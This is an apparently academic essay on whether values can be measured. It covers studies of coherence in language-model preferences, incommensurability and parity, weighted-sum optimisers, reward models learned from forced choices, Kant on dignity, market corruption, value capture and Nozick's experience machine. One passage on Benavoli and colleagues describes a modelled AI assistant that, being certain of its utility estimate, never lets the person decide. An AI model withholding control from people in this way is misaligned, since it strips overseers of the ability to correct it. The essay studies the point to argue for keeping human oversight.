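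In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one property. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but on average only 59.5% of the sequences of seven win rates never fell as the versions improved.

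Random error probably explains some of the failures, since a single small dip counts as a failure and most sequences rose overall, but it is unlikely to explain them all. Even if every mistake in the direct comparisons involved neighbouring versions, the models would have ranked neighbours correctly about 90% of the time. If all the choices came from one noisy scale, such clear improvements should usually also show up in comparisons with an evenly matched, unrelated option. Preferential gaps would produce the pattern that Ajayi and colleagues found, because a model could readily rank one version above another and still have no settled ranking of either against an unrelated option. Sensitivity to wording could also produce it.

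The evidence on whether more capable models are more consistent is mixed. Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74% of the tests and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 59%. Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4, and raised the smallest from 25% to 58%. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. They found that more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Both findings may be correct, because avoiding cycles is a weaker requirement than responding consistently to every small improvement.

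Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some preferences guide models' choices. For example, models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. But a utility fitted to choices may not predict anything else. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

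The models had room to improve, since the texts they wrote when simply told to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Promised outcomes also sometimes mattered, since models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. A person who would trade ten lives for one would presumably also work harder to save the one. Zhou and Ackerman's models showed no such connection, so reading the models' fitted utilities as goals is risky.

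Even perfectly consistent choices would not show that the underlying values were quantities. As Mazeika and colleagues note, preferences between outcomes that are certain to happen give only an ordinal scale. The sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities come from assuming bell curves, which makes the unit much like Fechner's. Suppose a machine always put lives first and used money only to break ties. Its choices among 500 outcomes would contain no cycles, and a utility function could match all of them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates by fitting smooth curves. If researchers fitted such a curve to the machine's choices about money and extended it far enough, they would find a price for a life, but the machine would refuse that price and any higher one.

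## Values that cannot be placed on a common scale

A preferential gap could be a fact only about one person. Tess prefers neither the month with her brother nor the archaeological dig, but one of them might still be the better way to spend her time. Value pluralists think that some gaps come from the goods themselves. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the idea prominent in a 1958 lecture. As Andersson and Herlitz recount in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may conflict because they are absolute values with no common measure. In 1986 Joseph Raz turned attention from abstract values to the options people choose between. If some gaps do come from the goods themselves, no evidence could give us even an ordinal scale that ranks every option by overall value.

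### Three claims that sound alike

People who call values incommensurable may mean any of three things. The first is that there are many values, none of which is just a form of another. The second is that the values share no unit, so nobody can say how much mercy a given amount of justice is worth. The third is that some pairs of options are unranked, meaning that neither option is better overall and the two are not equally good.

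Having many values does not by itself leave options unranked. A shopper can rank every possible basket of apples and oranges, including whether 3 apples and 4 oranges are better than 1 apple and 7 oranges. Options can also be ranked without a shared unit. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, grants that no unit measures both justice and mercy. But a state's policy of proportionate punishment clearly does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's decision to let someone off a parking ticket. Similarly, someone who would give up any amount of candy for a slightly better chance of survival has no exchange rate between the two, but can still rank every pair of options.

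Two options that cannot be ranked have no shared unit, because if we could measure both in the same unit, we could compare the numbers.

Goods can lack a common measure and still be completely ranked, which arguments about AI sometimes overlook. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) starts from Berlin's claim that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But the shopper has a complete ranking of two different goods, and a utility function can represent it. The conclusion needs a separate argument that some options are unranked.

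### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument of this kind is usually told about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France. He could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Suppose that staying is clearly better if he has only a 10% chance of reaching Britain, and that leaving is clearly better if he has a 95% chance. In between, it is hard to say. The argument then runs as follows:

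1. With a 60% chance of arriving, leaving is not better than staying, and staying is not better than leaving.
2. Leaving with a 65% chance is better than leaving with a 60% chance.
3. Leaving with a 65% chance is still not better than staying.
4. If staying and leaving with a 60% chance were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Leaving with a 65% chance would then be better than staying, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
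5. Therefore neither option is better, and they are not equally good.

As with the careers in law and philosophy, single numbers cannot represent how such options compare. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) likewise concludes that not even an ordinal measure is available for them.

The logic is hard to fault, so philosophers argue about steps 1 and 3. Both rest on our judgement that neither option is better, and that judgement has at least four explanations.

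### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps leaving is better once the chance exceeds an exact threshold, say 57%, that the student does not know. Step 1 would then be false, because leaving with a 60% chance would be better.

Chang argues against this explanation in *Hard Choices* (2017) with an example in which the chooser seems to have all the facts. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream and cinnamon noticeably improve the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. Nobody knows better than you how the desserts taste to you now, so Chang concludes that missing information is not the problem. The example is persuasive about tastes, but the student does not have the same authority about what he ought to do, and Chang has to extend the point to the student's case by analogy.

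Ignorance is the only one of the four explanations that could leave overall value merely hard to measure, because a complete ranking would exist for us to find. Even then, we could find it only if some evidence could reveal it. The student could learn more about each option from a map of the route and a doctor's report on his mother, but not how much each option matters. If no possible evidence bears on how much the options matter, the ranking exists but is unmeasurable in principle.

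Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks instead that "better" is an imprecise word, like "redder". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple is definitely not, but some colours between pure red and that purple are borderline. We could make "better" precise in many acceptable ways, and each would set a different threshold, such as 40%, 57% or 80%, for the chance above which leaving is better for the student. Leaving is definitely better only if it is better on all of them. With a 60% chance, leaving is better on some and not on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that leaving is better.

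Broome's main evidence is a puzzle about two choices. On Monday the student can stay or take a route with a 65% chance, and he stays. By Tuesday that route has closed, and he can stay or take one with a 60% chance, and he leaves. Neither choice seems wrong on its own, but he has ended up with a 60% chance when he could have had 65%. On Broome's account, he made a mistake. He should have left on Monday if the threshold is below 65%, and stayed on Tuesday if it is 65% or higher. At least one of the choices is therefore wrong on every acceptable threshold, though it may be indeterminate which one.

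Broome argues that if the options are simply unranked, it is hard to say what the student did wrong. But Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps is that they never take an option worse than one they have already turned down, and this rule would also have stopped the student on Tuesday. The puzzle therefore gives some support to vagueness but does not rule out the alternatives.

Broome's earlier, more ambitious argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if Y is definitely not better than X, but it is not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample about a traveller who prefers holidays in large countries but does not care how large they are. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland.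 The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would require France to be definitely large. Elson, who devised the example, defends the vagueness view without the principle.

If Broome is right, research cannot discover a single correct ranking, because our concept of "better" does not determine one. A committee could choose a precise meaning and measure by it, much as engineers chose a precise test of hardness, but other meanings would have been just as acceptable.

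### Incomparability and parity

Raz concludes from the small-improvement argument that leaving and staying are incomparable. Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation of value holds between them. In his view, further evidence would not help, because there is no hidden threshold to find and no vague word to make more precise.

Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds, but denies that the options are incomparable. With a 10% chance of arriving, leaving is clearly worse than staying, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that raising the chance by one percentage point is too small a change, in only one respect, to make comparable options incomparable, so they must still be comparable after enough increases to reach 60%. This is the weakest part of the case for parity, because the same argument would show that a man with a full head of hair is bald.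 Adding one hair to a bald man's head never seems to stop him from being bald.

Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity. The difference in tastiness between the sorbet and the pie is not zero, unlike the difference between the sorbet and itself, but it favours neither dessert. Single numbers cannot represent this, because one of any two different numbers is always larger. Parity leaves more room for measurement than incomparability does. Chang thinks we can say that sorbet differs more in tastiness from mud than lemon sorbet does from pineapple sorbet, even though tastiness has no unit.

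| Explanation | Leaving with a 60% chance, compared with staying | What measurement could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Better, worse or equal, but nobody knows which | A complete ranking, if some evidence bears on it |
| Vagueness | Indeterminate | Many complete rankings, none uniquely correct |
| Incomparability | No relation of value | A ranking with gaps |
| Parity | On a par | A ranking with gaps, plus rough sizes of differences |

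Under any of the four explanations, each part of the choice may still be measurable on its own. The student could estimate his chance of reaching Britain as a percentage and his mother's needs in hours of care.

### What weighted sums leave out

Engineers usually handle several goals by giving each a weight and adding up the weighted scores. This method can fail even when the options can be ranked. Suppose a city scores three bus timetables from 0 to 10 on speed and on access for outlying districts, and the scores are (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4). Many people would choose the third, because each of the others scores zero on one goal. But no choice of non-negative weights gives the third timetable the highest total.

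A weighted sum never ranks the compromise first, whatever the weights are. If speed has weight w and access has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w and 10(1 − w) for the first two options and 4 for the compromise. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so at least one of the first two totals is 5 or more.

On a graph, the straight line from (10,0) to (0,10) passes through (5,5), and (4,4) lies below it. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the general limit in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. Weighted sums can select only options on the outer boundary of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the options, so they cannot select a compromise that lies in a dent, such as (4,4). If the city could alternate between the two extreme timetables, it would average (5,5), and rejecting (4,4) might be sensible. If it has to choose one timetable permanently, it cannot achieve that average,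 and either extreme would leave one district without buses.

The problem here comes from adding with fixed weights, not from using a single number. The earlier welfare formula, √m + √u, ranks the compromise first, giving it 4 and each extreme 3.16. A better formula therefore solves the problem for someone who firmly prefers (4,4), since that person has no preferential gap. If the options are unranked, no formula that gives each option a single number can solve the problem.

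### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, drew a sweeping conclusion from parity. Machine learning needs a function that turns results into one number, and options on a par have no such numbers, so only people can settle choices such as which definition of fairness to adopt. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, objects that this argument does not say which AI technologies it covers and offers no remedy. Wang looks at the two main ways in which designers build systems with several goals, and asks whether either can detect a preferential gap. (Wang calls options with such a gap incommensurable.)

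A weighted sum cannot represent two options as incomparable, because one option's total is always higher than, lower than or equal to the other's. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score for each possible path, using weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios.

Pareto methods compare options without weighting the goals. They discard any option if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Researchers studying liver transplants in the United States simulated hundreds of rules for sharing organs between regions and recorded deaths, transport distance and inequality of access under each. They plotted the rules that survived this test and left policymakers to choose among them. But options can survive for different reasons. Wang gives the example of choosing between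 preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Both options survive because each is better on one goal, although nobody finds the choice hard. The baskets of 3 apples and 4 oranges and of 1 apple and 7 oranges also both survive, whether the shopper prefers one, is indifferent between them or has a gap in their preferences.

Wang suggests a design that could tell these cases apart. A system would contain several weighted sums, each with a different set of acceptable weights, and would prefer an option only if it scored higher on every sum. Tess's visit to her brother scores 8 for family and 4 for discovery, while the dig scores 5 and 7. With a weight of 0.4 on family, the visit loses by 5.6 to 6.2. With a weight of 0.6, it wins by 6.4 to 5.8. Adding £50 to the visit changes neither result, so the system would correctly report a gap instead of a tie. Wang's argument therefore applies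 to optimisers as designers build them now, not to every possible machine. People would still have to choose the range of weights and explain why 0.6 is acceptable and 0.61 is not.

Language models complicate the argument because their output can describe a choice as hard. Wang answers that the model imitates a decision-maker by predicting text and does not weigh goals of its own. Developers balance goals such as accuracy and harmlessness during training, but Wang regards this too as weighted-sum optimisation. Wang adds that no study had shown that language models can identify options with a gap, and that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish a gap from indifference or uncertainty.

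This last claim seems too strong for indifference. Chang notes in *Hard Choices* that Leonard Savage was already using small improvements in 1954 as a behavioural test to tell preference from indifference. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran a similar test on language models. Their results fit preferential gaps, but sensitivity to wording could also explain them.

Wang's other main claim is that AI agents could not resolve a hard choice even if they recognised it. By "resolve", Wang means forming a preference through deliberation where there was none before, not merely picking an option. If Sartre's student thinks it over and commits himself to the Resistance, he changes what he cares about. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents revise their goals in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but within limits and for purposes that their designers set. Wang relies on expert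 opinion here and does not claim to have a proof.

It is also unclear how much would be lost. Wang agrees that picking arbitrarily is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and an agent that picks one and sticks with it would avoid the student's trouble on Tuesday. For more important choices, an agent free to revise its goals might revise them in ways that nobody wanted. Chang would refer such choices to people.

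### Learning from forced choices

Developers who train a reward model on pairs of answers usually require raters to pick one answer from each pair. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what a machine would infer if the answers in some pairs were incomparable. They suppose that a person has two utilities and, when forced to choose, adds them with a weight that varies slightly each time.

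If Tess gives family a weight of w, the visit totals 4 + 4w and the dig totals 7 − 2w, so the visit scores higher when w is above 0.5. If her weight varies evenly around 0.5, she will choose the visit about half the time and often switch between the two, even though neither of her utilities changes.

Adding the £50 raises the visit's scores to 8.1 and 4.1. At her average weight, the improved visit scores 6.1, and the dig and the original visit both score 6. If the standard deviation of her weight is 0.1, she will choose the improved visit over the dig about 57% of the time and over the original visit every time. A learner that assumes one utility and the same amount of random error in every comparison would predict the same percentage for both.

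A person like Tess is fully rational, but Benavoli and colleagues prove that to such a learner she looks approximately like someone with a single utility who makes random mistakes, especially where her two utilities conflict.

Whether values can be placed on a common scale could affect whether a person or an AI assistant is in control. In one model, the assistant can act on its own, do nothing or let the person decide. If it is certain of its estimate of her utility and treats her departures from that estimate as errors, it expects a worse result when she decides, so it never lets her. If she can answer that two options are incomparable, and the assistant learns several utilities instead of one, then letting a rational person decide is never worse than acting on its own or doing nothing. In a simulation with 100 choices of this kind, a learner recovered two hidden utilities, up to relabellings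 that preserve their order.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of aligning AI systems with human preferences is "flawed from the start". Their proof shows that forced choices lose information. The amount lost in today's preference data depends on how many pairs the raters would have left unranked, and we cannot learn that number from the proof.

Adding an "incomparable" button may not be enough to identify incomparable answers. Wang doubts that most raters could reliably tell them from equally good answers, or from answers they are unsure about. Developers could instead test whether slightly improving one answer changes a rater's choices. Suppose a rater who sees the same pairs many times picks A over B half the time, and picks a slightly improved A over the original nine times in ten. A standard reward model then predicts that the improved A will also beat B nine times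 in ten. If the rater still picks the improved A over B only about half the time, one score per answer cannot represent that rater's choices. The test has to use a single rater, because a group split between people who firmly prefer A and people who firmly prefer B would produce the same pattern.

### Having to choose anyway

Economists can reply that these choices have to be made. A liver has to go to somebody, and whoever decides gives up some of one good for some of another. Spizzirri similarly argues that Pareto methods only postpone the weighing. The system must eventually take one option, and it can do so only by applying weights, picking arbitrarily or asking a person. An observer who recorded enough decisions could then calculate the weights they implied.

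We can learn something about trade-offs from people's choices. If the student would stay if he had a 10% chance of arriving but leave if he had a 95% chance, we learn limits on how much each option matters to him. Within those limits, however, we cannot infer that he thinks the option he picks is better. Broome points out that a rational person can choose without believing that either option is better. The donkey in the old story, which starved between two equal piles of hay, failed to be rational. Goodman similarly points out that if Alice takes pie over sorbet, it does not follow that she finds the pie at least as tasty, because the two may be on a par.

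An average weight calculated from many such picks doesn't measure what the goods are worth, though it may predict later picks fairly well. Suppose one transplant committee accepts 20 extra deaths a year for more equal access between regions, and the next committee accepts only 10. If both policies were within the acceptable range, neither committee misjudged the value of equal access. A system trained only on the first committee's decisions would apply that committee's exchange rate to every later case, even when the same committee, meeting on another day, would have chosen differently.

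## Dignity, price and goods that change when they are priced or scored

A transplant committee that accepts extra deaths to make access more equal implicitly sets an exchange rate between lives and equality. Immanuel Kant denied that people have any such rate. As Kumar explains in *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity* (2021), Kant wrote in the *Groundwork* (1785) that whatever has a price has an equivalent, while whatever has dignity has none. This could mean that a person's value is too large to write down, or that dignity is not an amount of anything. People often confuse Kant's claim with a different one, that pricing or scoring a good changes it.

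### Large, infinite or not an amount

Bader explains that, for Kant, a thing's price depends on its usefulness. A bus and a taxi that reach the station at the same time are equivalent for a passenger who only wants to get there. People have a price in this sense too. A hospital can replace an anaesthetist with an equally skilled one at the same salary. But the anaesthetist also has dignity, which means she matters apart from her usefulness, so paying for her work does not put a price on her as a person.

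Suppose dignity were a very large value, so that humiliating one person did 10 million units of harm, while a small convenience was worth 1 unit. Humiliating someone would then be right whenever it gave a small convenience to more than 10 million people. We could block this by making the value of dignity infinite, or by giving it lexical priority over everything that merely has a price. Bader points out that this protects people only against trades with things. One person's dignity still seems comparable with another's, so anyone who could prevent two humiliations by humiliating one innocent person ought to do it. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of people as mere means, whereas he told us not to use them that way. (A literally infinite value has another odd result. Infinity plus infinity is still infinity, so protecting two people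 would be no better than protecting one.)

Defenders of the value reading can answer that some values should be respected instead of promoted. Bader replies that Kant also bases a duty to help people in need on humanity, and a value that should only be respected could not explain that duty. On his reading of Kant, we promote states of affairs and respect things that already exist, and nothing is both promoted and respected. A parent promotes a child's health, which is a state of affairs, but respects the child. This argument depends heavily on Kant's theory of value, so philosophers who reject that theory can reject the argument, but the problem of trading one person against two does not depend on that theory.

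Bader concludes that dignity is a status. Kant's moral law tells us to act only on principles that others could act on too, and to have dignity is to count among these others. As with citizenship, nobody is more of a member than anyone else. Bader thinks people belong to this group because they are capable of acting morally. That capacity may come in degrees, but a status based on it need not. The right to vote, for example, depends on age, but a 60-year-old has no more right to vote than a 20-year-old.

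Kumar lists several rival accounts of what gives people dignity. Richard Dean, for example, holds that only people who actually act morally have it. On this account, evidence about people's conduct would bear on whether they have dignity. Critics object that Kant demands respect even for the vicious. Bader adds that if wrongdoers lacked dignity, they would also have no duties to the people who have it.

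Other things called dignity come in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word mostly meant elevated rank until about 1830–1850, and it can also mean composure under insult. Ranks have an order, and one patient can bear a painful examination with more composure than another. Only dignity as the equal status of all people is unmeasurable in principle, even on an ordinal scale. No evidence could rank people by this status, because everyone has it equally.

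### Counting violations

Inspectors can still count how often people violate dignity. Suppose staff at a nursing home left residents undressed in front of visitors 12 times in March and 6 times in April. The count is on a ratio scale, and halving it is an improvement. But it measures how the staff behaved, not how much dignity the residents have. Humiliating a resident doesn't use up her dignity, because the tenth humiliation wrongs her no less than the first.

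The count of violations is also a poor target. The home could reduce it to zero by refusing to admit anyone who needs help with dressing. A manager who cared only about the total would humiliate one resident to stop the staff humiliating two others, a trade that dignity, as a status, is supposed to rule out. The manager can use the count to find violations, but dignity, like a legal right, limits the acceptable ways to reduce them.

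### Whether money spoils what it buys

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that putting a price on some goods changes them, which Kant's distinction does not imply. Sandel (2013) begins by contrasting friends with kidneys. A hired friend is not a real friend, so the money destroys what the buyer wanted. But a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so any objection to selling kidneys must rest on other grounds.

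Sandel's other objection is that a market can corrupt a good, by which he means that people come to value it in a lower way than they should. Lobbyists in Washington pay people $50 an hour to queue for seats at congressional hearings. Vouchers could make this service affordable for everyone, but Sandel thinks selling access would still degrade Congress, because it treats representative government as a business.

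Sandel refers to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for the idea of higher and lower ways of valuing. She argues that people value different goods in different ways, and that they need areas of life outside the market in which to do so. Qizilbash (2019) notes that she explicitly claims market reasoning corrodes other values when it spreads beyond certain domains. If she is right, a price could predict exactly how many people will buy something and still misrepresent how they ought to value it.

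Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply that the meaning of money is a convention. Brennan summarises their argument in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015). People once thought life insurance expressed a wish to profit from death, but no longer do. If a market in kidneys would save many lives and exploit nobody, but our culture treats such sales as disrespectful, they think we should change the convention and allow the sales. In *Expressive Objections to Markets* (2016), Layman grants that the symbolism varies between cultures and matters less than the benefits of markets, but holds that the objections concern norms, not symbols.

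Brennan and Jaworski have a good case about kidneys, and perhaps about queues, but their argument works less well for friendship. Even in a culture where cash was the warmest present one friend could give another, someone who stopped visiting as soon as the cash stopped would not be a friend. Friendship cannot be bought because it depends on the reason for the visits, and changing what money symbolizes does not change that. We therefore cannot learn the value of a friendship from sales in any culture, because what is sold is not friendship.

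### Late parents, blood and forbidden trades

Whether prices change behaviour in practice is a separate question. *Markets, repugnance, and externalities* argues that critics of markets predict harmful effects without providing evidence. For evidence, Sandel and many others cite *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After recording late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. The fine ended at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published data.

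| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents in the six centres paid nothing for being late in either the first four weeks or the last four, but they were late more than twice as often in the last four. An economist who used these figures to estimate how much parents value extra time would get two different answers for the same price.

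Sandel argues that parents used to feel guilty about imposing on a teacher, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini consider this explanation but also offer one in which nobody's values change. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. On this account, parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they remembered this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between the two explanations. The second is a simpler explanation of why lateness stayed high after week 16, because the first must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has had a price.

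A French town had the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 after Asnières-sur-Seine introduced penalties at its 32 children's centres in 2013. The town had consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. This fits both explanations of the Haifa results, because the town appealed to parents' consideration for the staff and also made clear that they could face worse than a fine.

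In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood drives out voluntary giving. Deschamps and Pénin cite early studies in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered and larger payments raised it again. Later field experiments mostly found that incentives increase donations. Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due* cites a large Swiss experiment in which lottery tickets increased turnout at blood drives. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, working with the American Red Cross, found that people offered gift cards were more likely to donate, and that larger cards had larger effects, though some of these donors would otherwise have given blood elsewhere. We cannot tell from turnout whether donors still thought of their blood as a gift. That hardly matters to patients if the blood is safe, but it matters to anyone who,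 like Titmuss, values the giving itself.

Some people refuse to think about a price. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on saving a boy's life or on other needs of the hospital. Participants disapproved of an administrator who thought about this for a long time, even if the administrator then saved the boy. When the choice was which of two boys to save, they thought better of an administrator who took longer. A survey that asks how much money a life is worth may record disgust at the question. This disgust does not prove that money and lives cannot be compared, since people may refuse to think about a comparison they could make.

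### When a score replaces a value

A score can change what people want even if no money is involved. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes people with rich, subtle or still-forming values who encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number. Value capture happens when they adopt the simplified version unchanged and it comes to dominate their decisions.

Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, before the ranking existed, students often visited schools, asked about their different missions and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. The schools changed too, but Nguyen thinks they may have been responding to incentives, since a school that fell in the ranking quickly lost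 donations and applicants.

Suppose Nadia wants to defend immigrants in court and is choosing between two law schools. One ranks 15th, and the other ranks 60th but has an excellent immigration clinic. If she considers rank because a well-known degree would give her more influence, and weighs this against the clinic, she has what Nguyen calls an instrumental awareness of the ranking, and her values have not been captured. They have been captured if she still says she wants to help immigrants but compares schools only by rank. The capture is more complete if her goal becomes getting into the best school, and by "best" she means highest-ranked.

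Nadia might choose the first school in all three cases, so we can't tell from her choice alone whether the ranking has captured her. We could find out by seeing what she does if the magazine changes its formula and the schools swap places, though neither school has changed. If the ranking had captured her, she would switch. If she was only using it, she would consider how much influence each degree now offers and might well keep her choice.

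Capture differs from cheating. The teacher in Greenville who handed out the answers presumably knew that higher scores did not mean her pupils had learned more geography. A person whose values have been captured no longer notices the difference between the score and what it was meant to measure, or no longer cares about it. Capture also weakens a common check on a measure, asking people whether it reflects what they value. Students who learned from the ranking what makes a law school good will say that the ranking is accurate.

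Nguyen does not think value capture is always bad. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and many do walk more. He objects that institutions need measures that stay fixed and can be added up across thousands of people, whereas individuals do better if they can adjust their values to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he aimed to climb gracefully instead.

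### When a discreet measure would be enough

The Haifa study also shows that measuring something need not change it. In the four centres without a fine, researchers recorded late arrivals for 20 weeks and lateness did not rise. Whichever explanation of the fine is correct, the increase at the centres that introduced one came from charging parents, rather than from recording their lateness.

Low stakes do not always prevent capture. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and Nguyen reports that its creators warned loudly that it was a gross oversimplification. No reward depended on it, but governments still became preoccupied with their rankings. Two friends of a relative of his refused to go to the opera on holiday because it would not add enough steps to their counters. In both cases, those being measured could see their own scores,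 so researchers may have to withhold individual results to avoid capture.

Secrecy would not make friendship purchasable or turn dignity into an amount, and it can also do harm. Someone who secretly keeps a tally of a friend's favours is already a worse friend, and a researcher who records private conversations without permission wrongs the speakers. These are moral limits on gathering evidence, not proof that the evidence could not exist. A researcher could respect them by getting both friends' permission in advance and never telling either of them the score.

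## Contact with reality and meaning, which self-reports can miss

A questionnaire cannot reveal what a deceived wife does not know about her marriage. A general argument extends this point from one marriage to a whole life:

1. If a measure depends only on a person's experience, it gives the same score to any two lives that feel exactly alike from within.
2. Some lives that feel exactly alike from within are not equally good.
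3. Therefore no such measure can rank all lives correctly.

Step 1 is true by definition, as long as "experience" covers everything the person feels, thinks and remembers. It applies equally to a single question about satisfaction, an hourly diary and a perfect mood scanner. The dispute is about step 2. If step 2 is also true, we cannot measure how good a life is from experience alone, even in principle and even on an ordinal scale, though we might still measure it using other evidence.

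### Nozick's machine

The most famous defence of step 2 is a thought experiment from Nozick (1974), *The Experience Machine*. A machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, you would not know you were in a machine. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. In a version from 1989, you enter for life, and the question is whether this would be the best possible life, or tie for the best.

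Nozick argues against plugging into the experience machine because we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, and we want to be a certain kind of person. He asks whether someone who has spent years in the machine's tank is brave or kind, and answers, "It's not merely that it's difficult to tell; there's no way he is." On his view, a better test of courage wouldn't help, because there is no courage to detect. This may depend on how the machine works. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, points out that it could present you with options and let you choose between them, and someone who chose to run into what looked like a burning house might well be brave.

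Nozick argues against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. As Bramble states the objection, hedonism implies that plugging into the machine would be best for you, but it would not be, so hedonism is false. If Nozick is right, a measure of pleasure would rank the two lives in the wrong order, because the machine life feels better than the real one but is worse for the person living it.

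The 1989 version adds an example without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the child never detected. In the example, critics only pretend to admire the child's art, and the child's partner has secret affairs.

Nozick also objects that adding up happiness leaves out whether it rises or falls over a life. Suppose one person rates four successive periods of life 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another rates them 8, 6, 4 and 2. The totals are equal, but most of us would prefer the life that improves. This does not support step 2, because the two lives feel different as they go along, and the separate ratings show the difference.

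### What people choose

Philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to plug into the experience machine. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) refused. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that 71% refused a shorter version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

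In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to your door, says your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group of 24 students that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and another group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Three of the 24 chose the prison, and only half of the other group chose Monaco.

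De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine because they are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, compares it to a study in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% agreed to swap when offered the chance. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, also suggests that people may be avoiding risk.

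The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the 13% who chose reality in the prison version with the large majority who choose it in Nozick's original. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because someone who cares a great deal about reality might still not want to wake up in prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, though it comes from very few students.

Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of students said the machine would be best for Boris, compared with the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer for themselves. Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) attributes about 16 percentage points of the increase to removing distractions in the story, 12 to choosing for somebody else, and 12 to making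 neither life the familiar one.

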